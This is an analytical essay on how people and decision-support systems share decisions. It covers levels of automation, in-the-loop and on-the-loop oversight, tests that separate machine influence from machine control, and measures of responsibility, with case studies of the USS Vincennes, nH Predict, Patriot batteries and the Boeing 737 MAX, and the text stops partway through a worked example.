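# Human and machine roles in decisions that technology influences but does not control

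## What a machine can contribute to a decision

Many decisions now have two contributors, a person and a technical system. A radiologist reads a mammogram that software has already graded. A police officer uses a reoffending score when choosing between custody and release, and a bank officer sees a credit score when reviewing a loan application. In each case, the person makes the formal decision, but the machine has shaped what that person sees. Engineers, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers have all studied such arrangements, mostly using different vocabularies, so the terms need to be defined first.

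A decision support system supplies information, scores or recommendations to a person who makes the decision. Advice means any machine output that the person sees before deciding, including a ranked list of job candidates or a map with three dots on it. Advice does not have to come from artificial intelligence. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, covers both systems that run on fixed rules and systems that learn from data. That seems right, since a simple points table can influence a loan officer as effectively as a neural network can.

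A machine influences a decision when its output changes what a person is likely to decide, but the person can still decide otherwise in practice. It controls the decision when its output takes effect without anyone deciding the case. Most of the difficulty in applying this distinction is judging whether the person can, in practice, decide otherwise.

### Four stages and ten levels

Decisions can be partly automated, so the standard approach is to divide them into parts. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, used four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A machine can take over all or part of any stage and leave the rest to a person.

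Acquiring information includes sensing, record-keeping and filtering, and filtering already involves some choice about what a person will see. Analysis means using the information to work out what the situation probably is. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) formalize this step as the analyst, human or machine, assigning a probability to each possible state of the world. Selecting an action is a further step, because a probability does not determine what anyone should do. Carrying out the action means doing what was chosen, such as sending the letter or moving the money.

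A machine can take over a stage to varying degrees. The best-known scale for this predates the four stages and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remote-controlled underwater vehicles. The scale has ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one action, and the person does the rest. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns afterward, and at level 10 the computer acts with no human involvement.

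The scale's wording suits selecting an option and carrying it out better than the earlier stages. For example, it does not distinguish a machine that displays every record in a file from one that displays only five, though the difference could easily change the result.

Designers have used the scale to set limits. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, restates the ten levels in plain words and advises that for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, automation should go no further than level 4, where it suggests a preferred option. This limit leaves the action to a person but doesn't determine how often that person will do something other than what the machine suggests.

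### One loan application, stage by stage

Suppose a self-employed applicant asks a bank for a loan of 10,000 euros. If the process is fully manual, a bank officer requests tax returns and account statements, reads them, judges whether the applicant will repay, decides, writes the letter and orders the payment.

When software gathers the information, it pulls the applicant's account history and credit record, and the officer reads them and does everything else as before. Even this seemingly clerical help influences the decision. Meyer (2024) points out in *Doing AI* that data never fully represents reality, because people and systems record only certain parts of it. If the applicant has income that no database holds, the officer may never think to ask about it.

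Next, the software can also do the analysis by computing a credit score, which corresponds to, say, a 12 percent chance that the applicant will default. The officer still has to decide whether to lend, and that also depends on how much the bank would earn if the customer repays and lose if the customer defaults. If the bank earns 1,000 euros on a repaid loan and loses 9,000 on a default, lending breaks even at the default probability *p* where (1 − *p*) × 1,000 = *p* × 9,000, which gives *p* = 10 percent. At 12 percent the bank should refuse. If a default costs only 5,000 euros, the break-even point rises to about 17 percent and the same applicant should get the loan.

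At level 4, the software also selects the action. Someone else at the bank has already made that judgement by setting a cut-off at 10 percent, and the officer's screen reads "decline". The officer can still open the file, phone the applicant and approve the loan, so the machine only influences the decision, at least formally.

But suppose the bank allows the officer less than a minute per file, hides the records behind the recommendation, requires a written justification for each departure from it, and blames the officer whenever one of those departures ends in default. The officer would have the same formal power as before, but very few officers would use it. This is de facto control, in which a person formally decides but time, information, incentives or habit mean that the machine's output settles the result. The EDPS describes one of these pressures, the fear of overriding a system that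 later turns out to have been correct, and gives an example from policing. In 2017, Durham Constabulary in England introduced a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Police officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool, and critics worried that its output was in effect settling the decisions. The worry is reasonable, but frequent agreement does not prove it, because an officer who checked every file carefully would also often agree with an accurate tool. Distinguishing de facto control from careful agreement requires testing what the officer could and would have done differently.

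The last stage to hand over is carrying out the action. At level 5, the officer clicks "approve" beneath the recommendation and the system sends the refusal letter. At level 6, the letter goes out at five o'clock unless the officer stops it. At level 7, it goes out at once and the officer finds it in a log the next morning. The machine then has full control, because nobody has decided anything about this particular applicant, though people did decide, perhaps a year earlier, that applications above a certain risk would be handled this way.

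Which stages a bank automates matters more than how many. If an officer reads the documents and makes the judgement, and a machine then prints the letter and transfers the money, the bank has automated a whole stage but the officer still makes the entire decision. A bank can also combine several arrangements. It might refuse the riskiest applications automatically and send the middling ones to an officer with a score attached. The machine then controls the first group of decisions and influences the second, so whether "the bank's system" makes the decision depends on the application.

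### In the loop and on the loop

Public discussion of these arrangements mostly uses two phrases. A "human in the loop" must approve an action before it happens, while a "human on the loop" can stop a machine that otherwise acts without approval.

Writers use "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) try to define them by cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them. They call the first a gate and the second a switch. The change from one to the other falls between levels 5 and 6 of the scale. Baum and Laux argue that this is a change of kind, which the scale wrongly treats as one more increment.

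If the bank officer is out sick, applications pile up at level 5, but at level 6 the letters still go out at five o'clock.

Under this definition, a person who gives a required sign-off is in the loop, however mindlessly they give it. An on-the-loop officer who watches closely and lets a letter go has made no causal difference to that letter, even though the officer would have caught a bad one. Baum and Laux also apply "on the loop" to people who review past decisions every week or set limits in advance. These people can change how the bank treats later applicants, but they cannot help an applicant whose letter has already gone.

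Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better than a person in the loop who clicks "approve" on everything. The terms are most misleading here, because "in" sounds like the stronger safeguard. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a study of how interfaces affect oversight, adopts Baum and Laux's distinction and concludes that an approval step provides no oversight when people complete it as a matter of routine.

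Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would rather not use the loop metaphor for such decisions. It comes from machines like Sheridan's, which had a literal loop in which readings came back from the sensors, instructions went out to the motors, and an operator was part of the circuit. A loan decision has no such circuit, because the information comes from many sources and nobody routinely expects the outcome to be sent back to each of them. Wilson and colleagues add that "in the loop" can describe a colleague who is kept informed but need not act, or an operator in a control loop who is there to act. Organisations can exploit this ambiguity, and the paper's term for doing so is "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing.

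The first complaint does not apply to Baum and Laux's definitions, which are not circular because they depend on what would happen without the person. The second complaint still applies, because an applicant who knows that the officer is in the loop knows that somebody clicked, but not whether that person read the file.

### What "responsible" can mean

The word "responsible" is as confusing as "loop". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed this with a story about a drunken sea captain, retold in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. As captain, he was responsible for his passengers' safety. He drank every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. People said he was insane, but doctors found him responsible for his actions. The word means something different each time, and four senses matter for decisions that involve a machine.

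Role responsibility is the set of duties that come with a position. The bank officer has this responsibility for every application on the desk, before anyone has made a decision about it.

Causal responsibility is how much a person's or machine's contribution affected the outcome. It is the only one of the four that people readily apply to machines in ordinary speech, because it involves no blame.

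Moral responsibility means being a fit subject for blame or praise, or owing an answer, for an outcome. Most accounts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, require at least a causal connection between the person and the outcome, and usually some control over it. (The captain's sanity belongs here too, as a condition that a person must meet before blame makes sense.)

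Liability means being answerable in law, through damages, penalties or punishment. It can fall on a company when no individual did anything blameworthy.

Machines are especially likely to separate role responsibility, the duty to do a job, from causal responsibility, the effect a person has on the result. Douer and Meyer list several ways in which an operator can have the duty but little effect. The organisation may assign the job without granting the authority to do it. The system may be so opaque that an operator who has the authority cannot tell when to use it. Even when the operator has both authority and understanding, chance events in the machine or the world may outweigh anything the operator does. The bank officer with under a minute per file has full role responsibility for each refusal but perhaps very little causal responsibility for any of them. People disagree about whether blame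 and liability should depend on the officer's duty or the officer's effect on the result, and calling the officer "responsible" without saying in which sense hides that disagreement.

### "The computer decided" and "a human decided"

Suppose the bank refuses the applicant, who phones to ask why. The person who answers says the computer decided. When the applicant complains in writing, the bank replies that a member of staff decided. Both accounts of the refusal can mislead.

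The phrase "the computer decided" leaves out the people involved. Meyer describes algorithmic decision support as a long series of human choices of three broad kinds: whether to use an algorithm for this decision, how to build it, and what to do with its output. In the bank, someone picked the data sources and the period they would cover. Someone else judged that a default costs 9,000 euros and not 5,000, and for an applicant at 12 percent, that judgement alone determined the decision. These people never saw the application, but they had more influence on the outcome than the officer did.

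Saying that a human decided can leave out a large contribution from the machine. Meyer contrasts an algorithm that processes thousands of credit applications an hour with a person who needs several minutes to consider one carefully. At 3,000 applications an hour and five minutes each, careful review would need 250 officers working without a break. If the bank employs ten, each application gets twelve seconds. An officer may approve every refusal, but twelve seconds is hardly enough time to read the applicant's name and the machine's recommendation. The EDPS adds that a recommendation is itself the result of a series of automated steps, so a person who accepts it because a machine produced it has, in effect, left the decision automated. Under EU law, producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision, which further complicates the bank's claim that a human decided.

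An accurate answer to the applicant would describe each step that led to the refusal. Software collected the records, and a model built by the bank's risk team estimated a 12 percent chance of default. This was above the team's cut-off of 10 percent, so the application was refused, and an officer who had twelve seconds to object did not do so.

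## Telling influence from control

Telling de facto control from careful agreement means looking at the person's opportunity to refuse, where refusing means departing from the machine's output in either direction. Five questions cover most of it:

1. Authority: who has the formal power to decide?
2. Time: can that person refuse in the time available?
3. Information: does the person know anything relevant that did not come through the machine?
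4. Options: who set the choices on offer?
5. Cost: what does refusing cost the person?

### What each test catches and misses

The authority test identifies arrangements in which nobody has power over the individual case, such as the bank's fully automatic refusals. It is the easiest test to apply because job descriptions and regulations usually show who has authority, but it cannot detect de facto control.

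The time test compares how long the person has with how long a person needs to notice a problem, check it and act. At the bank, the person had twelve seconds and needed about five minutes. The time needed is harder to estimate because designers tend to imagine an operator who is alert and already knows what has gone wrong, which is often untrue of real operators. The test also fails to detect the problem when an officer has a whole afternoon per file but can see only the score.

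That officer fails the information test, because someone who knows only what the machine displays can disagree with it only by guessing. An officer who can phone the applicant can check independently. Two screens fed by the same sensor count as one source, so it is easy to overstate how independent a check is. The test covers the information a person has, which they may not use. Someone who passes can still be subject to automation bias, the tendency to follow machine advice instead of checking other available information.

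The options test detects influence that occurs before the person starts deciding. If software reduces 200 job applicants to five, a recruiter can choose freely only among those five. But nearly everyone chooses from options that someone else set, and limits set by a manager or a statute are no sign of machine control. It is more important whether the machine selected the options for this particular case, and whether the person can add to them.

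Who chose the rule behind the menu also matters. In *AI as Mediator*, Williamson (2021) imagines someone who adopts a rule to take an umbrella whenever the forecast puts the chance of rain above 30 percent. The phone supplies the number each morning, but Williamson argues that the person remains autonomous and responsible for getting wet. This is convincing for umbrellas, where one person picks the rule, can drop it tomorrow and suffers if it fails. It is less convincing at the bank, where the risk team picks the rule, the officer applies it and the applicant goes without the loan.

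The cost test detects incentives, but it needs care because some penalties have nothing to do with the machine. A doctor who wrongly sends a heart patient home faces terrible consequences with or without one. The machine's hold on the decision grows when the penalty is for departing from its output, or when the organisation punishes mistaken departures more than mistaken agreement. Suppose a bank officer suffers a penalty *D* after departing from a correct recommendation and a penalty *F* after following a wrong one. If *q* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, a purely self-interested officer departs only when *qF* > (1 − *q*)*D*, or *q* > *D*/(*D* + *F*). With equal penalties, the officer departs whenever the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If the penalty for a mistaken departure is nine times as large, the officer departs only when more than 90 percent sure that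 the recommendation is wrong. If following the machine never carries a penalty (*F* = 0), the officer never departs, however much time and information the bank provides.

Adding the answers up into a score would be a mistake, because one bad answer on time, information or cost can be enough for de facto control, even if the other answers are good. Good answers on all five establish only that the person could refuse. How much the person actually contributes has to be measured separately.

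### Meaningful human control

The tests apply to one person at the moment of decision. A different approach covers the whole arrangement, including the people who designed it. It grew out of the debate over autonomous weapons, in which campaigners and diplomats settled on the phrase "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers a definition. It starts from the observation that a person can be in the loop but lack the information or options to affect what matters. A person can even make a large causal difference without control in the relevant sense, for example by misunderstanding what the system can do.

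The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are morally responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a phobia of going outside may see an excellent reason to go and still stay in, because the process behind that behavior doesn't respond to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on this theory by treating a machine and its operators together as one such process, and arrive at two conditions.

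The first is tracking, which requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain "respond" using Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, which asks what a person would believe if the facts were different. For example, a targeting system that must check for children would have to register them if they were present and register their absence if they were not, and then change its behaviour as the commanders' reasons require. A system can have a good record without meeting this requirement. They give the example of an image classifier that sorted wolves from huskies correctly, but did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

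Their second condition, tracing, is that the outcome can be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and appreciates their own responsibility for it. The analogy is with a drunk driver, who was in no state to drive well at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of the earlier choice to drink. Similarly, a pilot ought to check before take-off that the cockpit will allow them to carry out their duties. If the designers have made that check impossible, responsibility shifts to the designers.

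Tracking and tracing can lead to a different conclusion from the five tests. A fully automatic system might satisfy both conditions if it faithfully follows its designers' reasons and they understand it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, and also that a system under meaningful human control may pursue bad goals. A bank's algorithm that cheats applicants exactly as the directors intended would count as being under such control. The narrower tests are still needed because tracking and tracing don't show an applicant whether anybody considered the application.

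*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) raises a more basic problem. Tracking assumes that the relevant reasons, once weighed, favour one option, and often they don't. Kozlovski borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither career need be better, but they are hardly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the choice, and for most people it wouldn't. A system that has to recommend one option in such a case cannot be tracking the balance of reasons, because that balance doesn't favour either option.

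Kozlovski considers three proposals for making tracking workable. The first restricts the system to good reasons, rather than whatever motivates its user. The second sets moral boundaries on the conditions in which the system may operate. Both can leave several acceptable options. The third ranks reasons by how closely they bear on the system's behaviour, and Kozlovski objects that this requires a common scale which may not exist. An officer deciding how to deal with mutinous soldiers has to weigh justice against deterrence and reconciliation, and giving each a made-up number would not reveal a correct punishment.

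Tracing is also weakened. If a system recommends giving an organ to patient A, and the explanation cites A's age, the doctor still cannot say why A should have it rather than B, whom other factors favour. Kozlovski concedes that blame may still be possible, since it may be enough to know that the system did not use a clearly bad reason.

The objection seems right, but it does not defeat a weaker version of tracking, which requires only that a system never produce an option the reasons rule out, even where they leave several others open. This version is enough to condemn firing on an airliner. It does not settle who should choose among the acceptable options, and there a machine can take over, unnoticed, a choice that a person ought to make.

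### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system gathered radar tracks and displayed them to the crew. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who investigated for the Navy that year, found that Aegis had recorded the airliner correctly. Its tapes showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code. But crew members told the captain that the aircraft was descending, and one reported a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

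Fogarty concluded that the equipment had worked as designed, and attributed much of the error to stress and to sailors interpreting new data to fit what they already expected. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, blames the display. It did not show how fast a target's altitude was changing, so the crew had to compare readings taken at different times and calculate the change in their heads or on scratch pads. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, partly supported this view when he endorsed Fogarty's report, noting that the large screen the captain was watching did not display altitude at all. The two explanations are compatible, because a crew that has to work out for itself whether a target is climbing can more easily arrive at the answer it expects.

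The captain of *Vincennes* had the authority to fire once he had told his superior what he intended. He had about three minutes and forty seconds to decide after learning of a possible threat. That was long enough for David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS *Sides*, to track the same aircraft and judge that it was not a threat, though he was not fighting gunboats at the time. The captain of *Vincennes* also had information from outside Aegis. His crew had radioed warnings and received no reply, and a sailor had checked a list of commercial flights and missed this one.

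Holding fire could have gotten sailors killed. An Iraqi air attack on another American ship, USS *Stark*, had killed 37 the year before. But that danger came from the possibility of misjudging the aircraft, and the captain faced no penalty for disagreeing with Aegis. A captain who had followed the machine's data more closely would not have fired. Aegis influenced the decision through what it displayed and how, but people analyzed the data and chose the action. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the radar tracked the relevant facts, but the ship as a whole did not.

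### nH Predict

The American health insurer UnitedHealth Group owns naviHealth, a company that reviews how long patients stay in skilled nursing facilities after leaving hospital. Its reviewers use a tool called nH Predict. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, an article critical of insurers in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, the tool compares each patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. In November 2023, the family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle, sued along with other patients. UnitedHealth had covered about 19 days of Lokken's rehabilitation, and the family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

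The two sides describe the same process very differently. UnitedHealth Group says in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that it divides the work between about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, and about 122 medical directors, who are physicians. In its account, coordinators may approve further coverage but may not deny it. When they cannot establish that care is medically necessary, they refer the case to a medical director, who applies Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on nH Predict. The insurer says the tool helps families and staff plan for discharge and helps coordinators choose when to review a case.

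The patients' *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the insurer set targets for keeping stays within 1 percent of the days the tool projected, and that it disciplined and fired employees who deviated. Brown (2023), in the *Wisconsin Law Journal*, traces the target and the threat of discipline to internal documents that the news site STAT reviewed. UnitedHealth denies the allegation in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

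How much such a target would constrain a coordinator depends on whether it applied to each patient or to an average across patients. One percent of a 20-day stay is about five hours, so a target for each patient would leave the coordinator practically no discretion, and any three-day extension a clinician thought necessary would miss it. If the target applied to an average, a coordinator with 50 patients and 1,000 projected days between them could go over by ten days in total, and could give one patient two extra weeks by cutting at least four days from other patients' stays. The coordinator could then reject the machine's projection in some cases, but would have to limit how often.

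The insurer's account is strong on the authority test, because only a physician can deny coverage. It is weaker on the other tests. The tool's estimate helps set the date of a review, and at each review the coordinator either extends the stay or refers the case to a medical director, who can end it. If coordinators were also disciplined for long stays, the estimate could determine when coverage came under threat, even though no medical director ever looked at it. Whether it also determined the denials would depend on how freely the directors disagreed with the referrals. On paper, the directors appear to have enough time and independent information, since they review each patient's clinical records.

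Kozlovski's objection is strongest in this case. Good clinicians often differ on whether a patient should go home after 17 days or 20, and the reasons may not single out an answer. A tool that produces a single number gives one answer anyway. This does little harm when the number is used as a planning estimate, but a 1 percent target would turn the tool's answer into the rule.

Two statistics are prominent in discussion of the lawsuit, but neither shows whether the tool or people made the decisions. The first is an alleged error rate of 90 percent, which HEALTH CARE un-covered explains is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. Those patients probably had stronger cases than average, so the rate cannot be applied to all denials. Even an accurate error rate would not show whether the tool or the physicians made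 the errors. The second statistic comes from a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is more informative, but UnitedHealth introduced the tool together with a new company and its reviewers, so the increase does not show how much each contributed.

The case itself may produce better evidence. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. He let two contract claims continue, about whether the insurer kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works and whether its makers designed it to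 supplant physicians' decisions. The order also covers documents, going back to November 2017, on how the staff who make recommendations about post-acute care are evaluated, paid and disciplined. These are close to the documents one would request to apply the options and cost tests. The insurer does not have to produce the source code or the underlying data, and the court expressly postponed deciding whether the tool makes coverage decisions.

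No court has answered that question yet. In its September 2026 filing, UnitedHealth noted that the court had not certified the case as a class action. In May, the magistrate judge had given the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask for certification and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (Elkins, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). Those dates may have changed. At a hearing on 1 September, the judge allowed the insurer to amend its defence, extended the deadline for the patients' experts to 14 October and told both sides to propose new dates for the remaining steps (*Minute Entry*, 2026). The patients had opposed the amendment, arguing that the insurer had waited too long to raise a defence based on the premiums it files with regulators (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026).

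### Patriot batteries, 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system whose software classifies radar tracks, for example as aircraft, ballistic missiles or anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. In semi-automatic mode, a person is "in the loop" because an operator has to order each launch. The battery can also run in automatic mode, where it fires unless an operator stops it, and the person is then "on the loop".

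During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

Sources differ on how long the operators had. Cummings, drawing on a report by the Army's air-defence command, gives them ten seconds to veto a computer solution. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado, published in 2004, put the time at about one minute. The figures probably describe different things. Ten seconds is the time to stop a launch the computer has already selected, while the British inquiry describes a crew that had to decide whether to fire and chose to.

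A minute is very little time, and the battery's crew had almost nothing to check the classification against. They interrogated the track electronically and got no friendly reply, possibly because the Tornado's transponder had failed. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through another unit's radio. The inquiry thought that the crew would probably have recognised a friendly aircraft if they had had a better picture of the surrounding airspace. It also thought that the software would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed, if the crew had held fire. A short delay might have been enough to save the aircraft, but the Army had trained its crews to engage early and trust the system.

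Other people had set the crew's options long before. The criteria for classifying something as an anti-radiation missile covered many such weapons from around the world and were not tailored to those Iraq had. The crew saw the resulting label and had to choose between firing and waiting. As on *Vincennes*, waiting could be deadly if the threat was real, and in this case the crew could be killed. Unlike on *Vincennes*, the machine's classification indicated that the crew was under attack, so the output itself made holding fire look dangerous.

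In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It described the operating protocol as largely automatic and recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training. It also noted that real targets had been rare, with nine ballistic-missile engagements compared with some 41,000 coalition flights. If, for illustration, the software had mistaken one friendly flight in a thousand for a missile, there would have been about 41 false missiles alongside nine real ones, and an operator who trusted every missile label would have been wrong about four times in five. Trusting the system made sense for the dense missile attacks Patriot was designed to counter. Over Iraq in 2003, it meant that operators could veto the system's decisions but had little reason to think they should.

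When a battery ran in automatic mode, the machine had control and the operator had a brief chance to interrupt it. In the Tornado case, the machine is better described as having de facto control, since the battery's crew formally made the decision but had little to base it on except the machine's label.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added flight software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. During manual flight, when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down, without a pilot's approval. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

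On 29 October 2018 the sensor in use on Lion Air Flight 610 was reading about 21 degrees too high. In its 2019 final report, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee describes how MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down and the captain trimmed it back up more than twenty times. The crew then lost control, and all 189 people aboard died. On 10 March 2019 a false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and another 157 people died. Ethiopian investigators found that one sensor had read 74.5 degrees while the other read about 15.

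In law, the captain commands the aircraft. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew had authority over a system they did not know existed. They still had ways to counter it. Switches on the control column moved the stabiliser back, though MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released them. Two cutout switches on the centre console disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor. The previous day, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, used the cutout switches and landed safely.

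That flight is the best evidence that refusal was possible, but its crew had an extra pilot in the cockpit, and the Lion Air crew faced several alarms at once, including a warning of an imminent stall and conflicting speed and altitude readings. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, up to 2.5 degrees at a time. A pilot who reacted in four seconds, as US certification guidance assumed, would stop it after about 1.1 degrees, but after ten seconds it would have completed its full movement. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

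The Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS and how to override it, because Boeing and regulators had issued instructions after the first crash, but doing so was still difficult. They used the cutout switches, but then could not turn the stabiliser by hand against the force of the air. When they restored electric power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. There is dispute over how much of this the aircraft caused. The US National Transportation Safety Board argued that the crew also contributed by using too little electric trim before the cutout and by leaving the engine thrust high, which increased the force on the tail.

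The pilots had some independent information, including the view outside, the other pilot's instruments and the feel of the controls, but MCAS used none of it. MCAS clearly fails the tracking condition, because it would have pushed the nose down whether or not the nose was high. Tracing does not lead to the Lion Air pilots, because they could not have made the check that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect of a pilot before take-off. The people who understood the software, or were in a position to, worked at Boeing.

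Boeing's revised software compares both sensors, acts only once for each event and cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter with the control column. It still controls that movement, because it acts without the pilots' approval, but they now have a much better chance of overruling it.

### The four cases side by side

The entries for nH Predict separate the insurer's account from the patients' allegations where the two differ.

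| Test | USS *Vincennes* | nH Predict | Patriot | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | The captain | A physician for denials; coordinators can only approve or refer | The crew, by ordering a launch or by vetoing one | The captain, though MCAS acted without approval |
| Time to refuse | About 3 minutes 40 seconds | Probably enough | About a minute for the Tornado; ten seconds for a veto | Seconds for each movement, amid other alarms |
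| Information from outside the machine | Radio, a flight list and other ships, all poorly used | Clinical records and contact with patients | Very little; poor communications with headquarters | The view outside and the feel of the controls; no mention of MCAS in the original manual |
| Who set the options | The Navy's rules and the captain; Aegis supplied data | Medicare and the insurer; the tool's estimate helped set review dates | Army rules and the software's classification | Boeing; the pilots could only counter or disconnect |
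| Cost of refusing | None for doubting the display; possible attack if wrong | Discipline or dismissal, allegedly; the insurer denies it | Possible death if the label was right; training against delay | Hard physical work and lost attention; after the cutout, trimming by hand |

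## Measuring the human share of a decision

A person who passes all five tests could refuse the machine's output, but may still add almost nothing to the resulting decisions. Several researchers have tried to measure what the person adds. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) sorts formal measures of causal responsibility by what they assess: whether a party can force an outcome, whether its act was pivotal, or how much it changed the outcome's probability. Other measures, for people working with machines, are based on information theory. The pivotality measure and the best-known information-theoretic one can give opposite results for the same person, so the choice between them matters.

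### Pivotality

Lawyers often test causation by asking whether the harm would have happened but for someone's act. This test gives odd results when there are more causes than the outcome needed. If a candidate wins a vote 11–0, no single ballot made a difference, so by this test nobody's vote caused the victory. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, instead measure how close each party came to making the difference. Let *N* be the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that party's act. The party's degree of responsibility is 1/(*N* + 1), or zero if the act was not a cause. In the 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch sides before any remaining vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, it is 1 for everyone on the winning side.

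Now suppose a loan needs signatures from all three officials, and all three sign. Any of them could have stopped the loan alone, so *N* is zero and each scores 1. If all three refuse, two would have to change their minds before the third's refusal made a difference, so *N* is two and each scores 1/3.

These scores need not add up to 1. Those of the three officials who sign add up to 3, and those of the eleven voters to 11/6. In a later paper, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), Halpern admits that the definition is naive and considers replacements. One halves the score for each change needed, which would give each of the eleven voters 1/32. Another counts how many different changes would make a voter decisive. He also cites some evidence that people assign responsibility roughly according to 1/(*N* + 1), and later evidence that they also consider how many such changes there are.

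The main problem with applying pivotality to a person working with a machine is that it gives the full score even to someone who approves whatever the machine signals. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, recall a well-known example from the debate about autonomous weapons. An operator sits in an isolated room and presses a button to authorise firing every time a light goes on. Nothing fires without the button, so the operator scores 1, and so does the machine that turns on the light. These scores correctly show that the shot depended on both, but they don't reflect the fact that anyone who can see the light can predict what the operator will do.

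Douer and Meyer also object that calculating pivotality requires knowing what every party did in a particular past event, whereas a designer wants to know how much the operator will contribute on average over future cases, in which the machine and the world both behave partly by chance. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that methods based on the actual causes of an event tend to put disproportionate blame on whoever contributed more to it. This is a reason for caution about inferring blame from any causal score.

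### What the machine's output leaves unexplained

Douer and Meyer's Responsibility Quantification model, or ResQu, bases the person's share of a decision on how well the machine's output predicts what the person does. The share ranges from 0, when the output predicts the person's action perfectly, to 1, when it doesn't help predict it at all.

The model measures this with entropy, which is how uncertain an outcome is before anyone sees it, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. If someone acts on 20 cases in 100, their decisions have an entropy of 0.72 bits, because "no action" is usually the right guess. In general, entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over the possible outcomes, where *p* is each outcome's probability.

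Let *X* be the person's choice and *Y* the machine's classification. *H*(*X*) is the entropy of the choice, and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the average entropy that remains once the classification is known. The human share is

*H*(*X*|*Y*) / *H*(*X*).

Suppose two reviewers each handle the same 100 cases, of which a machine has flagged 20. Reviewer A acts on 19 of the flagged cases and 1 of the others. Reviewer B acts on 15 of the flagged cases and 5 of the others. Both act 20 times, so each reviewer's decisions have an entropy of 0.72 bits before accounting for the flags.

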